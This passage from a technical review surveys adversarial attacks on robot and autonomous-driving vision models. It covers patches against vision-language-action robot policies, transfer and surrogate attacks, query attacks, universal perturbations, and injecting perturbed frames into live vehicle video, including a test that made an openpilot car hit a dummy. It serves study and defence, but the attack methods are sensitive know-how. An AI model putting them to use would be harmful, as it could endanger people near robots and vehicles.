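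With 30 frames, OpenVLA failed in 81% of simulated runs. That rate is hard to compare with the earlier results, because UADA with 10 frames caused failures in only 12% of runs on the longest tasks in this study, while in the other two studies OpenVLA fails in nearly half of such runs even without a patch. The attack also needs the model's attention maps and gradients, so the setting limits what the attacker has seen of the task much more than what the attacker knows about the model.

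The strongest evidence comes from a physical test in which a printed 18-by-18-centimetre patch stood in the workspace of a real ROKAE arm, facing an overhead camera. In 50 runs without the patch and 50 with it, the arm's success rate fell from 72% to 12% for putting a bottle into a pot, and from 58% to 8% for moving a toy tiger between bowls.

The UADA team also printed a patch and tested it on a Universal Robots UR10e arm. They reported that the attack succeeded more than 43% of the time in 100 runs of three tasks. Since OpenVLA fails at almost a quarter of simulated tasks even without an attack, the patch may not have caused all of the arm's failures.

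In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) replaced the patch with a small patterned ball, which they designed using only the model's outputs. In simulation, the ball lowered average success across π0 and another model, RDT, by 31.2% to 39.9%. They also demonstrated it on a real two-armed robot. All these tests on real arms changed the scene in front of the camera, not the captured video.

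### Grasping and drone vision

Older robots often use a separate network for each job. A grasp-quality network scores possible grips on an object, and the robot uses the one with the highest score. As with the driving planners, an attacker only has to make a bad grip score higher than the best one. Wang and colleagues cite *Physical and Digital Adversarial Attacks on Grasp Quality Networks* (Alharthi and Brandão, 2024) among studies in which small changes to pixels or to an object's shape made grasps worse and less stable.

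If a drone's network outputs a steering angle or a speed, the attacker can use the same regression losses as for a car. Drones and ground robots may also estimate their position with visual SLAM, which builds a map from video while locating the camera within it. *Adversary is on the Road* (Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes patches that compromised both the location and the map. Such errors can be more dangerous for a drone than for a robot arm on a bench, because a drone has to keep correcting its position to hover, while the arm can usually stop.

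### How robots differ from cars

Robot arms generally move more slowly than cars, so a person has more time to intervene. The attacker also has more time to compute a perturbation, because π0 carries out several actions before it processes another picture. Each altered picture can therefore control several movements.

Robot tasks also consist of long sequences in which errors can add up. Puthumanaillam, Dongre and colleagues (2026) give a bound for this in *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*. They attack the written instruction, but the mathematics applies to wrong actions from any cause. If dₖ is the distance between the robot's actual state and the intended one, and eₖ is the error in its action at step k, then

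$$d_{k+1} \le \alpha\, d_k + L\, e_k$$

where L measures how strongly an action affects the state and α how much of an existing deviation carries over. With α = 1.1, an error in the first of 20 steps can be about six times as large by the end. With α = 0.9, it shrinks to about a seventh.

Closed-loop tests fit this account. *BadWAM* (2026) changed every pixel within an L∞ budget to attack world-action models, which predict how the scene will develop as well as what to do. Failed runs usually drifted off course gradually, without one obviously disastrous action. Under one form of the attack, the success rate stayed at about 40% to 43% even with up to 20 attempts per task, compared with nearly 100% without the attack. Wang and colleagues found that on short tasks, by contrast, an arm could often correct small deviations in time.

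A camera on the robot's wrist can help it resist attacks, but can also be a target. Xu and colleagues suggest that the extra view helps explain why π0 resisted EDPA better than OpenVLA did. But DRIFT needed only the wrist view. *RefCloth* (2026), which uses a patterned tablecloth, compared the two cameras on π0.5. Altering only the wrist view lowered the success rate by 23 percentage points, compared with 10 for the main view alone. The cloth changed about three times as many pixels in the wrist view, which probably explains part of the gap.

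A robot arm measures its own joint angles, so the camera's view of the arm can be checked directly, unlike a car's view of the road. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) uses mismatches between those angles and the camera image to detect adversarial patches. In simulation, this raised the success rate under three patch attacks from 0–7% to 42–73%.

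Carmakers usually keep their models' weights private, but many leading robot models have public weights, so an attacker can compute white-box perturbations without access to the robot. Some of these perturbations also work on other models built from the same public backbone. Getting altered pixels into a robot may also be easier than getting them into a car. Wang and colleagues point to exploitable weaknesses in the Robot Operating System, a widely used framework for connecting a robot's programs, and to network attacks that disrupt localisation and planning by injecting data. An intruder who could replace camera frames inside such a system would have the access that the pasted-patch and FreezeVLA experiments assume.

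## Why a perturbation can fool a model the attacker has never seen

An attacker who lacks the target's weights can still exploit transferability, the tendency of a perturbation computed on one network to fool another. The survey *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025) distinguishes transfer between architectures, between training datasets and between tasks, such as from classification to object detection. An attack on a private driving model may have to transfer in all three ways at once.

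### Training a stand-in

In the surrogate method, the attacker obtains a surrogate, a model that does roughly the same job as the target, uses a white-box attack such as PGD to compute a perturbation against it, and feeds the altered picture to the target. The easiest surrogate is a public model. An attacker who can submit pictures to the target can also train a surrogate to imitate it.

Papernot and colleagues did this with targets that returned only a label. The attacker starts with a few pictures, such as ten of each handwritten digit, has the target label them, and trains a network on the answers. The attacker then makes a new picture from each old one:

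$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \lambda\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x F_{O(x)}(x))$$

O(x) is the target's label for x, F is the surrogate's score for that label, and λ sets the size of the step. The target labels the new pictures, the attacker retrains the surrogate on the larger set, and the cycle repeats. The new pictures lie in directions where the surrogate's output changes quickly, so the attacker learns a lot about the target's decision boundaries from their labels. The surrogate failed to learn when the queries were chosen with random noise instead.

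The team attacked models that three online services, MetaMind, Amazon and Google, had trained and hosted for the team's own accounts. MetaMind's network misclassified 84.24% of the pictures computed on the surrogate. The number and type of layers in the surrogate made little difference. Amazon's and Google's models misclassified 96.19% and 88.94%, although the surrogates in those tests used logistic regression, a much simpler method.

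Each cycle doubles the set of pictures, so starting with n pictures and running ρ cycles takes n·2^ρ queries. With 100 pictures and six cycles, that is 6,400 queries. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) limits the growth by doubling the set for only σ cycles and then adding a fixed number κ of pictures per cycle, for a total of n·2^σ + κ(ρ − σ) queries. With σ = 3 and κ = 400, the same attacker needs 2,000.

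### Similar decision boundaries

A perturbation causes an error by moving a picture across a decision boundary. If a second network has almost the same boundary in that area, the picture crosses that one too. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017), Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues measured the distance between different models' boundaries and found them close together in every kind of direction, not just adversarial ones. They also estimated that successful perturbations span a space of about 25 dimensions and that two models share a significant part of it, which gives the attacker many directions that work on both.

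Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, also found that the decision boundaries of five ImageNet classifiers were well aligned. But the networks' gradients were orthogonal (at right angles to one another), so it is surprising that a gradient attack transfers at all. The high dimension of image space may explain part of this. In an image of 150,528 numbers, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 1/388, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. Two gradients with a cosine of 0.05 are 87 degrees apart and look orthogonal, but if the loss is roughly linear, a step along one would raise the other network's loss about 19 times as much as a random step of the same length.

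The perturbations in this study were also large, with a root-mean-square change of about 23 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale, nearly three times the change from shifting every pixel value by 8. At that size, 61% to 95% of the pictures computed on one network fooled another. Perturbations with a root-mean-square change below 2 fooled the network they were computed on but transferred poorly.

*Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) discusses two objections to this account. The first is that networks with similar boundaries should give the same labels. The second is that similarity works both ways, while transfer often works better in one direction than the other. The paper replies that the boundaries don't need to be similar overall, as long as each network has one between the original picture and the altered one. That is true almost by definition, though, and doesn't explain why separately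 trained networks so often have boundaries in the same places.

### Features that people cannot see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, trace the shared boundaries to the training data. They call any number computed from a picture a feature. For two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature f is useful if it tends to agree with the label, and robustly useful if it still does after the worst allowed perturbation:

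$$\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] > 0 \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\, y f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

A non-robust feature is a pattern that helps predict the label but that a small perturbation can change. An example might be a faint texture that occurs more often in pictures of cats than of dogs. Training rewards a network for using any pattern that predicts the label, so two networks trained on similar pictures will probably learn many of the same non-robust features. A perturbation that changes those features then affects both networks.

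To test this, the team altered each training picture so that an ordinary network gave it a chosen wrong label, then stored the picture under that label. In one version, the wrong label depended on the true one, so that every cat might become "dog". To a person, the whole dataset looked mislabelled. They trained a new network on it and tested the network on normal pictures with correct labels:

| Training data | CIFAR-10 | Reduced ImageNet |
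|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random wrong labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, wrong labels fixed by class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the strongest evidence. A network that had learned the visible shapes would call every cat a dog and get almost everything wrong. Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The network could only have reached 43.7% by learning from the perturbations.

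There is less evidence about transfer itself. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on data altered with a ResNet-50 network. Architectures that learned more from this data were also more vulnerable to perturbations computed on ResNet-50. That fits the theory, but five architectures are a small sample, and one that resembled ResNet-50 might both learn more from the data and be more vulnerable for some other reason. Ilyas and colleagues also cite Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed perturbations that don't transfer and found that a network could not learn a good classifier from them. This supports the link between transfer and useful features, and shows that some adversarial examples have another cause.

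*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes how general these features are. It found that non-robust features from ordinary labelled training became largely useless in self-supervised learning, which needs no labels, and it calls them shortcuts specific to one way of training. If so, a surrogate trained with labels may be a poor guide to a target trained in another way.

A newer account concerns how networks store features. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, start from the fact that a network often represents more features than it has dimensions. It must then store some features in directions that are not at right angles, an arrangement called superposition. If h holds the network's internal numbers, vⱼ is the direction for feature j, and aᵢ is the strength of feature i, then reading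 out feature j gives

$$v_j^\top h = a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i\, (v_j^\top v_i)$$

If the directions that represent two features have a dot product of 0.3, raising one feature by 1 raises the reading of the other by 0.3. The total effect of other features on a reading is called interference. An attacker can slightly change many unrelated features so that their interference adds up in favour of the wrong class.

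Stevinson and colleagues tested this on small artificial networks that had to fit seven classes into two dimensions. When the training inputs were unrelated, networks with different random starting weights arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred between them. When the inputs were strongly correlated, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement, and 98% of attacks transferred. In networks with as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. The team also found similar interference patterns across training runs of image classifiers, but the transfer rates above come from the artificial networks. They conclude that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability, but don't claim that it always does.

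The two accounts may be compatible. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) used artificial data in which certain features were non-robust by design. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly those features, which left fewer to pack together. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) says superposition may be the main explanation, but that no explanation is widely accepted. All these accounts predict more transfer between models trained on similar data.

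### Making perturbations transfer better

*Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) reports that between a few per cent and almost all adversarial examples may transfer to another model, depending on the models and data. Building the perturbation in repeated small steps can reduce transfer, because it fits the perturbation to quirks of the surrogate model. Several techniques reduce this overfitting.

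Momentum keeps a running total g of past gradients and steps in the direction of its sign:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x L(x^t, y)}{\|\nabla_x L(x^t, y)\|_1} \qquad\quad x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})\big)$$

Dividing by the L1 norm, the sum of the gradient's absolute values, gives every gradient similar weight, and μ sets how much of the past total to keep. Suppose the scaled gradient for one pixel is 3, then −2, then 3. The basic iterative method moves the pixel up, down and up again. With μ = 1, the running totals are 3, 1 and 4, so all three steps go up. The brief reversal, which may be peculiar to the surrogate, doesn't change the pixel's direction.

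With random input transformations, the attacker resizes, shifts, rotates or masks the image before each gradient computation. The attack therefore finds a perturbation that still works when the view changes, rather than one that needs every pixel exactly in place. The attacker can average the gradient over several transformed copies, much as Athalye and colleagues did to break randomised defences.

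An ensemble attack uses several surrogates at once. For a target label t, it can minimise

$$-\log\Big(\sum_k w_k\, F^{(k)}_t(x+\delta)\Big)$$

where F⁽ᵏ⁾ is the k-th surrogate's probability for that label and the weights w add up to 1. A perturbation that fools several different networks is less likely to depend on the quirks of any one of them.

Attacks on intermediate features target the numbers in a middle layer instead of the final label, because different networks tend to represent similar things there. The Feature Importance-aware Attack masks random parts of the picture many times and averages the gradient with respect to each feature. Features that matter across these masked copies get large weights, and the attack suppresses them.

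Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, compared more than 100 transfer attacks under the same conditions. They used 1,000 pictures and an L∞ budget of 16/255, double the usual budget for CIFAR-10. Except for the ensemble, every attack in the table below used ResNet-50 as its surrogate. ResNet-50, VGG-16 and Inception-v3 are convolutional networks, which scan a picture with small filters. ViT and Swin are transformers, which divide it into tiles and compare the tiles with one another. The figures are the shares of pictures misclassified:

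| Attack | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2% | 54.6% | 32.8% | 11.9% | 19.4% |
| Repeated small steps | 99.6% | 36.5% | 17.7% | 7.5% | 15.7% |
| With momentum | 99.9% | 57.9% | 37.4% | 14.5% | 28.1% |
| Momentum, random resizing | 98.7% | 71.0% | 57.1% | 27.5% | 45.3% |
| Momentum, feature importance | 98.0% | 71.2% | 40.2% | 12.6% | 33.1% |
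| Ensemble of four convolutional networks | surrogate | surrogate | surrogate | 32.2% | 65.3% |
| OPS | 99.8% | 98.8% | 98.7% | 90.6% | 96.3% |

Repeating FGSM's step doubled its success on the surrogate but reduced it on every other network. OPS, the strongest attack in the comparison, combines many transformations with random perturbations. Its results show that a very different network design offers much less protection than the earlier rows suggest. But attacks that gather gradients from many copies of a picture need much more computation, and Wang and colleagues urge researchers to report how much they use.

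The percentages count every misclassification, including any that would have happened without an attack. An adversarially trained network in the same study misclassified 39.7% of pictures when the attack used repeated steps and 40.6% when it also used momentum. The small difference suggests that most of these errors would have happened without an attack.

### Querying the target for every picture

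A query attack needs no surrogate. SimBA, the Simple Black-box Attack, changes the picture by a small amount s in one random direction, such as a single colour value, and checks the target's probability for the correct label. If the probability falls, the attack keeps the change. If not, it tries the opposite change, and if that also fails, it tries another direction. The directions are all at right angles to each other, so after k successful changes the perturbation has an L2 norm of s√k. With s = 0.2, 1,000 successful changes give a norm of 6.3, about half the norm from changing every colour value in a 224 by 224 pixel picture by 8/255.

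An attack of this kind can take thousands of queries. Against a moving car that processes 30 frames a second, each query uses one frame, so 1,000 queries take 33 seconds and 10,000 take about five and a half minutes. At 100 km/h, the car travels 0.9 km and 9.3 km in those times. SimBA also relies on the picture staying the same between queries, but the view from a moving car changes with every frame.

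Query attacks are therefore practical only on a test bench, where the attacker can repeatedly show the system one recorded frame and read its output, and the resulting perturbation is for that frame alone. Training a surrogate with 6,400 queries would take about three and a half minutes at the same rate, but the attacker only has to do this once and can use different scenes. Large numbers of queries are also easy to detect, as Papernot and colleagues acknowledge. A variant for vehicles, M-SimBA, converges faster by steering towards the class that the network most easily confuses with the correct one. *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* still describes it as too slow for real-time use.

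### Adversarial Flow Matching

Adversarial Flow Matching (AFM) attacks the transformer part of a driving model, called the backbone, without using the planner behind it. It alters the picture through an image generator. An encoder compresses the picture into a shorter list of numbers, and the generator, run backwards for one step, converts the list into noise z. The attack adds a change δ_z to the noise and a change δ_u to the generator's estimate u of the path from picture to noise:

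$$z_{adv} = (z + \delta_z) - \big(u(z+\delta_z) + \delta_u\big)$$

A decoder then turns z_adv back into a picture. The attack can change each number in the compressed representation by at most 0.03, but has no fixed limit on how much it can change each pixel. Since the generator takes only one step, δ_u simply shifts the end result.

The attack chooses the two changes to maximise

$$J = 3\,L_{\text{road}} + 4.5\,L_{\text{attention}} - 6\,\big|\sigma(z_{adv}) - \sigma(z_{clean})\big|$$

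L_road measures how far the backbone's features move from their original values, with the lower 45% of the picture, where the road usually is, weighted three times as heavily as the rest. L_attention measures the same movement but gives more weight to the areas the backbone relies on most. The last term keeps the spread σ of the compressed numbers close to normal so the picture still looks realistic.

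"One-step generation" describes only the generator, and the attack repeats that step in 50 rounds of optimisation. It takes about 6.7 seconds per picture, long enough for a camera to deliver 200 frames. DiffAttack, which uses a slower kind of generator, takes 10 to 11 seconds, while PGD takes less than two.

The study tested two driving models on recorded frames from CARLA. TransFuser combines a camera with lidar, and SimLingo is a vision-language-action model. An attack counted as a success if the new trajectory led to a collision, left the road or deviated too far from the lane. AFM, using gradients from the target's own backbone, succeeded on 69% of TransFuser's complex scenes, 88% of its common ones, and 86% to 87% of SimLingo's scenes. PGD succeeded more often in every case (85% to 97%), but its changes were much easier to see.

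For the transfer test, the study computed each perturbation on one model and applied it to the other. The table includes two further attacks, PerC-AL and NCF, which alter colours. The shift is the average distance between the original and the new trajectory:

| Attack | SimLingo to TransFuser: success | Shift | TransFuser to SimLingo: success | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 8.40% | 0.331 m | 47.21% | 1.268 m |
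| PGD | 8.40% | 0.316 m | 50.71% | 1.337 m |
| DiffAttack | 12.61% | 0.474 m | 48.36% | 1.270 m |
| PerC-AL | 3.36% | 0.165 m | 45.79% | 1.207 m |
| NCF | 8.61% | 0.390 m | 45.00% | 1.206 m |
| AFM | 12.82% | 0.506 m | 46.68% | 1.192 m |

AFM transferred best to TransFuser, but beat DiffAttack by only 0.21 percentage points. The high success rates for attacks computed on TransFuser and tested on SimLingo are doubtful. All six attacks scored between 45% and 51%, even though they work in very different ways. NCF fooled TransFuser itself in only 7% to 15% of cases, yet it apparently fooled SimLingo in 45%. SimLingo may have driven badly on TransFuser's pictures even without an attack. A test with unaltered pictures would settle this, but the table doesn't include one.

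The closed-loop test ran SimLingo on ten routes in CARLA and altered every tenth frame, using SimLingo's own backbone to compute the perturbations. The car completed the full routes without an attack, but on average only 17% of the distance under AFM and 23% under PGD. AFM had the highest off-road rate of any attack, 40% compared with 16% for PGD, but it caused fewer collisions than PGD, an average of 1.5 compared with 2.4. The paper contrasts this "active hijacking" with attacks that merely freeze the car, although the car also got stuck on six of the ten routes under AFM. At 30 frames a second, altering every tenth frame would require a new image every third of a second, 20 times faster than AFM can produce them, so the simulator presumably paused while AFM computed each one.

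The paper calls AFM a grey-box attack, but the access it needs is much closer to white-box. The label is fair in that the attack never uses the planner's weights, but grey-box usually means the attacker knows the kind of model and not its weights. Computing gradients through a backbone requires the weights of the backbone and any layers before it. In TransFuser, the transformer modules sit inside the image encoders, so the attacker needs a large part of the trained network.

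According to the paper's conclusion, AFM needs no parameters or gradients, only the knowledge that the target contains a transformer. This is true of the transfer test, where AFM succeeded in 12.8% of cases in one direction and a doubtful 46.7% in the other. The attacks with success rates of 69% to 88% all used the target's own gradients.

### What a realistic attacker has

In *Crash Course*, Marchiori, Brighente and Conti (2024) reviewed 14 studies of evasion attacks on driving tasks and identified four things an attack may require. They argue that access to the model's parameters is often unrealistic because manufacturers guard them. Access to the model's output is easier, but the attacker would have to own a copy of the car's recognition model to query it. Direct control of the input is realistic only for someone who has already broken into the car's internal network. A physical patch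 doesn't require breaking into the network, but the attacker must know which road the car will take.

*Crash Course* mainly recommends keeping model architectures closed until effective defences exist, though it admits that this is security by obscurity. It argues that transfer attacks are a poor way to attack closed models, citing earlier work in which simple changes to the picture often did better than attacks computed on surrogates. The newer benchmark weakens that argument, since OPS fooled every undefended network in it at least 90% of the time. *Crash Course* is also a work in progress that relies on the literature rather than experiments of its own, and its argument does not apply to openpilot, whose models are not closed.

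Marchiori and colleagues argue that as cars automate more tasks, a generic attack has more chances to disrupt something, but an attacker who has never seen the model still struggles to force a particular error.

### Shared backbones, shared data and identical fleets

Developers often build on the same public models, which could help an attacker considerably. SimLingo, for example, uses InternVL2, a public model that combines a vision encoder with a language model. An attacker could download InternVL2, compute a perturbation on its encoder and try it on SimLingo. Training for driving can change the encoder's weights, and the AFM study didn't test how well a perturbation computed on the original encoder would work after such a change. Testing this would show how much an attacker gains from knowing only which public model a system uses.

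Shared datasets could have a similar effect even when architectures differ. Research models for driving often learn from the same few datasets, such as nuScenes or recordings from CARLA. If Ilyas and colleagues are right, these models will pick up many of the same faint patterns. A carmaker's private recordings are harder to imitate, but they also show lanes, signs and cars, so models trained on them may learn some of these patterns too.

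An attacker may not need transfer within a fleet, because cars with the same model version have identical weights. A perturbation that fools one copy of the network fools every copy that receives the same input, so someone who extracted the model from one car could prepare a white-box attack on all of them. But each car's cameras record a different scene, so the attacker would need a universal perturbation or a new computation for every frame. They would also have to break into each car separately to get access to its video.

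### Where transfer fails

Many attacks still fail when the two models have different architectures. In the benchmark, the momentum attack fooled VGG-16 four times as often as ViT. Driving models differ in more ways than classifiers do because they may use different sensors, camera positions and outputs. This may explain why no attack computed on SimLingo reached 13% on TransFuser.

Preprocessing can also weaken a perturbation before it reaches the network. Wang and colleagues note that several studies pass pictures to the target as exact decimal numbers, and recommend saving them as ordinary image files first, which rounds the values and may compress them. Two defences in their comparison clean each picture before classifying it, one with a trained denoiser and the other with a diffusion model. With these defences in place, the momentum attack caused errors on 17.9% and 13.3% of pictures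 respectively, but OPS caused errors on 98.1% and 88.9%, so cleaning does not reliably stop attacks. An attacker who uses a surrogate against a car has the added difficulty that they may not know how the target crops, warps and scales its frames.

Targeted attacks, which try to force a label the attacker has chosen, transfer worst. Liu and colleagues found that perturbations computed on a single network almost never made another network output the chosen label. Perturbations computed on their ensembles did so for a large proportion of pictures, but in the newer benchmark a basic ensemble of four convolutional networks succeeded on less than 1% of pictures for each of four transformers. The best method in that benchmark, L2T, which learns which transformations to combine, succeeded on 80.5% of pictures for VGG-16 and 41.5% for ViT. Steering a car towards a particular lane is a targeted goal.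 An attacker who relies on transfer is more likely to cause some error than a specific one, and many errors are harmless.

The commercial targets in these studies were all online image services. Papernot and colleagues attacked three, and Liu and colleagues fooled a fourth, Clarifai, without knowing its training data, model or list of labels. The driving results come from two research models in a simulator, and neither study tried a transferred digital perturbation on a production car's network.

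## Perturbing live video inside the vehicle

Most of the attacks described so far altered recorded or simulated images. To attack a moving vehicle, an intruder also needs write access to its video feed and must finish altering each frame before the driving network processes it.

### Where an intruder could change the data

| Insertion point | Access the attacker needs | What the attacker can change |
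|---|---|---|
| Wiring between image sensor and processor | Physical access, to fit extra hardware | Raw frames |
| Network between camera and driving computer | Control of another device on that network | Frames in transit |
| Memory of the driving computer | Malicious code on that computer | Frames, before or after cropping and scaling |
| AI accelerator, the chip that runs the network | Malicious code or a tampered chip | The network's input, after any checks on it |
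| Between the network and the motors | Malicious code or write access to the control bus | Steering and speed commands |

In *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2023) rank malicious code in the driving software as the strongest position for an attacker. Such code can change anything from the images to the commands, and it could run on a whole fleet, whereas a device connected to one car's internal network affects only that car.

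Research on these attacks usually assumes that the attacker has already broken into the system. Nguyen and colleagues call their threat model "post-compromise", and *Adversarial Perturbations Against Real-Time Video Classification Systems* (2018) likewise assumed an attacker who could already intercept the video or had installed malware. The experiments therefore measure what an attacker could do with this access, but provide little evidence of how hard it is to get.

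### The time limit

The attacker must read each frame, compute the perturbation and write the result back within 33 milliseconds at 30 frames a second, or 50 milliseconds at openpilot's 20. If the attack runs on the vehicle's own computer, it also competes with the driving network for processor time.

Attacks that start over on every frame are usually too slow. In one simulated test, 20 gradient steps against an object detector took about a second per picture, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres. Ordinary video editing is also slow. In *Fast Object Removal Attacks on Safety-Critical Video-based Perception Systems*, Hasan, Salek and colleagues (2026) erased pedestrians and vehicles from a fixed roadside camera's video by pasting in background from earlier frames. Each frame took 74 to 172 milliseconds on a graphics card. The method also needs a fixed camera, because earlier frames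 from a moving car show the background from a different position.

### One perturbation for every frame

An attacker can avoid the live computation by preparing a universal perturbation, a single pattern v that works on many different pictures. With N sample pictures and a function J that measures progress towards the attacker's goal, the problem is

$$v = \arg\max_{\|v\| \le \varepsilon} \; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} J(F(x_i + v))$$

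PGD can solve this approximately by averaging the gradient over the sample. On the road, the attacker only has to add v to each frame and clip the result to valid pixel values, which takes far less time than running the network once.

A single pattern used on every image is somewhat weaker than noise computed separately for each one, since it isn't fitted to any particular image. The difference can be modest. Against the driving planners that Bouzidi and colleagues tested, a single pattern still did much of the damage that separately computed noise did.

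Other studies have adapted the idea to different tasks. *UniAda* attacks steering and acceleration together, adjusting the weight of each goal during the optimisation. On three driving models, it increased the steering error by 2.9 to 8.6 degrees more than the closest competing attack. *Structured Universal Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection for Video Sequences* (Jacob, Shao and Kasneci, 2025) attacks object detectors and penalises the perturbation's nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values. The penalty favours simple, structured patterns, which in this attack are concentrated in the background.

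Sadi, Talukder and colleagues (2021), in *Attacking Deep Learning AI Hardware with Universal Adversarial Perturbation*, propose storing the pattern in the vehicle's memory and adding it to the image at the accelerator, where software that inspects the camera's frames would not detect it. They demonstrated this in a joint simulation of the software and chip design, without a vehicle. They argue that the attacker needs to know only the network's general task, because universal perturbations transfer between models. That is optimistic for driving systems, because perturbations transfer unevenly between architectures.

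A fixed pattern also can't respond to the scene. It may push the steering left in every frame, but it can't follow a particular pedestrian as the car approaches.

### Training a network to produce perturbations

A generator is a network trained in advance to turn an image into a perturbation for that image. The slow optimisation happens during training, so each new frame needs only one pass through the generator.

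Jeon, Yook and colleagues, in *Adversarial Object-Aware Steering Attacks for Autonomous Driving Systems*, used this method to steer a simulated car into a chosen object. A detector finds the object's horizontal position t in a picture of width W, and the attack converts it into a steering command between −1 (full left) and 1 (full right):

$$y = \frac{t - 0.5\,W}{0.5\,W}$$

If the object is at pixel 240 of a picture 320 pixels wide, the command y is 0.5, halfway to full right. Training adjusts the generator G to minimise the squared difference between y and the driving network's output F(x + G(t, x)).

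The car hit the target in 90% of 40 attempts, compared with 17.5% under random noise and 10% with no perturbation. On average, its steering differed from the intended command by no more than about 1% of the full range. But the targets stood still and the car drove at no more than 15 km/h. The training loss also contains no term for the size of the perturbation, so the result doesn't show that a faint perturbation would work.

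Yoon, Jafarnejadsani and Voulgaris (2022), in *Learning When to Use Adaptive Adversarial Image Perturbations against Autonomous Vehicles*, attacked simulated vehicles that follow an object by keeping its detection box in the centre of the image. The perturbations from their generator hide the real boxes and create a false one. A second network learns by trial and error where to put the false box, using a summary of earlier frames to estimate what the vehicle is doing. A third component estimates how well the perturbation will work and decides whether to use it on the current frame.

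The table gives the share of 50 runs that ended in a collision. The "20 steps" column is the slow attack that took about a second per picture:

| Simulated task | No attack | 20 steps | Generator | With memory | With memory and timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone flying to a car | 0% | 0% | 74% | 76% | 52% |
| Driving among cars and trucks | 0% | 0% | 18% | 36% | 20% |
| Following a car | 0% | 30% | 66% | 74% | 76% |
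| Following a car in traffic | 6% | 4% | 30% | 2% | 10% |

In traffic, the attack was rewarded when the vehicle fell more than 50 metres behind the car ahead, so it could succeed while causing few crashes. The comparison with the slow attack is less informative in that row, because the perturbation was scaled down so far that its measured size was zero. Yoon and colleagues report that the slow attack did as well as theirs once its scale was at least four times larger. A generator's main advantage may therefore be that it works both at low strength and at full speed.

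They also attacked a real drone, a small DJI Tello that followed a bottle around an office. The drone connected over Wi-Fi to a desktop computer, and the attack kept learning during the flight. The drone crashed after the attack had trained for ten minutes. This shows that the method can work outside a simulator, though an attacker would rarely get ten minutes to train on the target.

### Continuing from the previous frame

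Zhou and colleagues optimise the perturbation during the drive without starting again on each frame. Their attack on openpilot makes the car ahead seem farther away, so that the cruise control accelerates towards it. The attack locates the car ahead and changes only the pixels there that most affect the distance estimate. When the next frame arrives, it moves and resizes the existing perturbation to fit the car's new position and continues optimising it. Successive frames look similar, so progress from a few optimisation steps on each frame accumulates.

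The attack also waits until the car is close to the one ahead and gaining on it. RoboTack, an earlier research attack, learned its timing from data, but Zhou and colleagues derive theirs from a general analysis of when acceleration is dangerous. In closed-loop simulations with no emergency braking or driver, they compared four versions, running each 1,000 times:

| Perturbation | Timing | Runs ending in a collision |
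|---|---|---|
| Carried over between frames | Chosen | 100% |
| Five Auto-PGD steps per frame | Chosen | 53.4% |
| Random values | Chosen | 0.7% |
| Carried over between frames | Random | 3.5% |

The attack changed no pixel value by more than 0.015 on the 0-to-1 scale, or about 4 steps out of 255. Timing mattered even more than the optimisation method. On openpilot's hardware, finding the car ahead took about 10 milliseconds, and the paper reports that the attack added about 1.5 milliseconds. Both fit easily into the 50-millisecond cycle, although 1.5 milliseconds is remarkably short for a step that needs a gradient.

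The team then tested the attack on a Lexus NX running openpilot. With the car parked 10 to 50 metres behind another, the perturbation changed the estimated distance by an average of 16.2 metres. On the road, they gave the altered images to a copy of the network that didn't control the car, and its distance estimates rose by an average of 15.3 metres.

Finally, they let the attacked system drive. The Lexus approached a dummy car, made of plastic pipe and a photograph of a car's rear, at a set speed of 28 mph (45 km/h). It kept a safe distance without the attack but hit the dummy during the attack. The paper gives no collision rate for this test, and the software was a 2021 version of openpilot, but the result is direct evidence that faint changes to live video can make a full-size car hit something.

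### Attacking a small robot's camera and its steering

Nguyen and colleagues compared several insertion points on one machine, a wheeled robot driving at 1 to 2 metres per second. A ResNet-18 network takes each picture and predicts the point on the road that the robot should head for, and a controller turns the horizontal position of that point into a steering command. Each run had five seconds of normal driving and eight seconds of attack, with ten runs per attack. The steering deviation is the average distance between the command under attack and the mean command in normal driving:

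| Attack | Steering deviation | Added processing time | Fewer frames per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | – | – |
| Altered steering output | 0.72 | 2.1% | 0.3% |
| PGD | 0.42 | 3,360% | 68.5% |
| Synthetic road picture | 0.34 | 9.0% | 0.8% |
| FGSM | 0.27 | 23.8% | 21.1% |
| Random noise | 0.20 | 8.4% | 1.2% |
| Delayed frames | 0.07 | 1,317% | 75.4% |

PGD made processing take about 35 times as long, even though it ran on only every third frame. Altering the output took almost no time. Nguyen and colleagues suggest a monitor could recognise attacks by such patterns of delay and steering.

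The steering figures are harder to rank. The result for altered output has a 95% confidence interval of 0.23 to 1.22, which includes the PGD result. The size of the altered-output result also depends largely on the false command the attacker chooses. The team didn't measure the robot's actual path, so none of the figures shows whether it left its lane.

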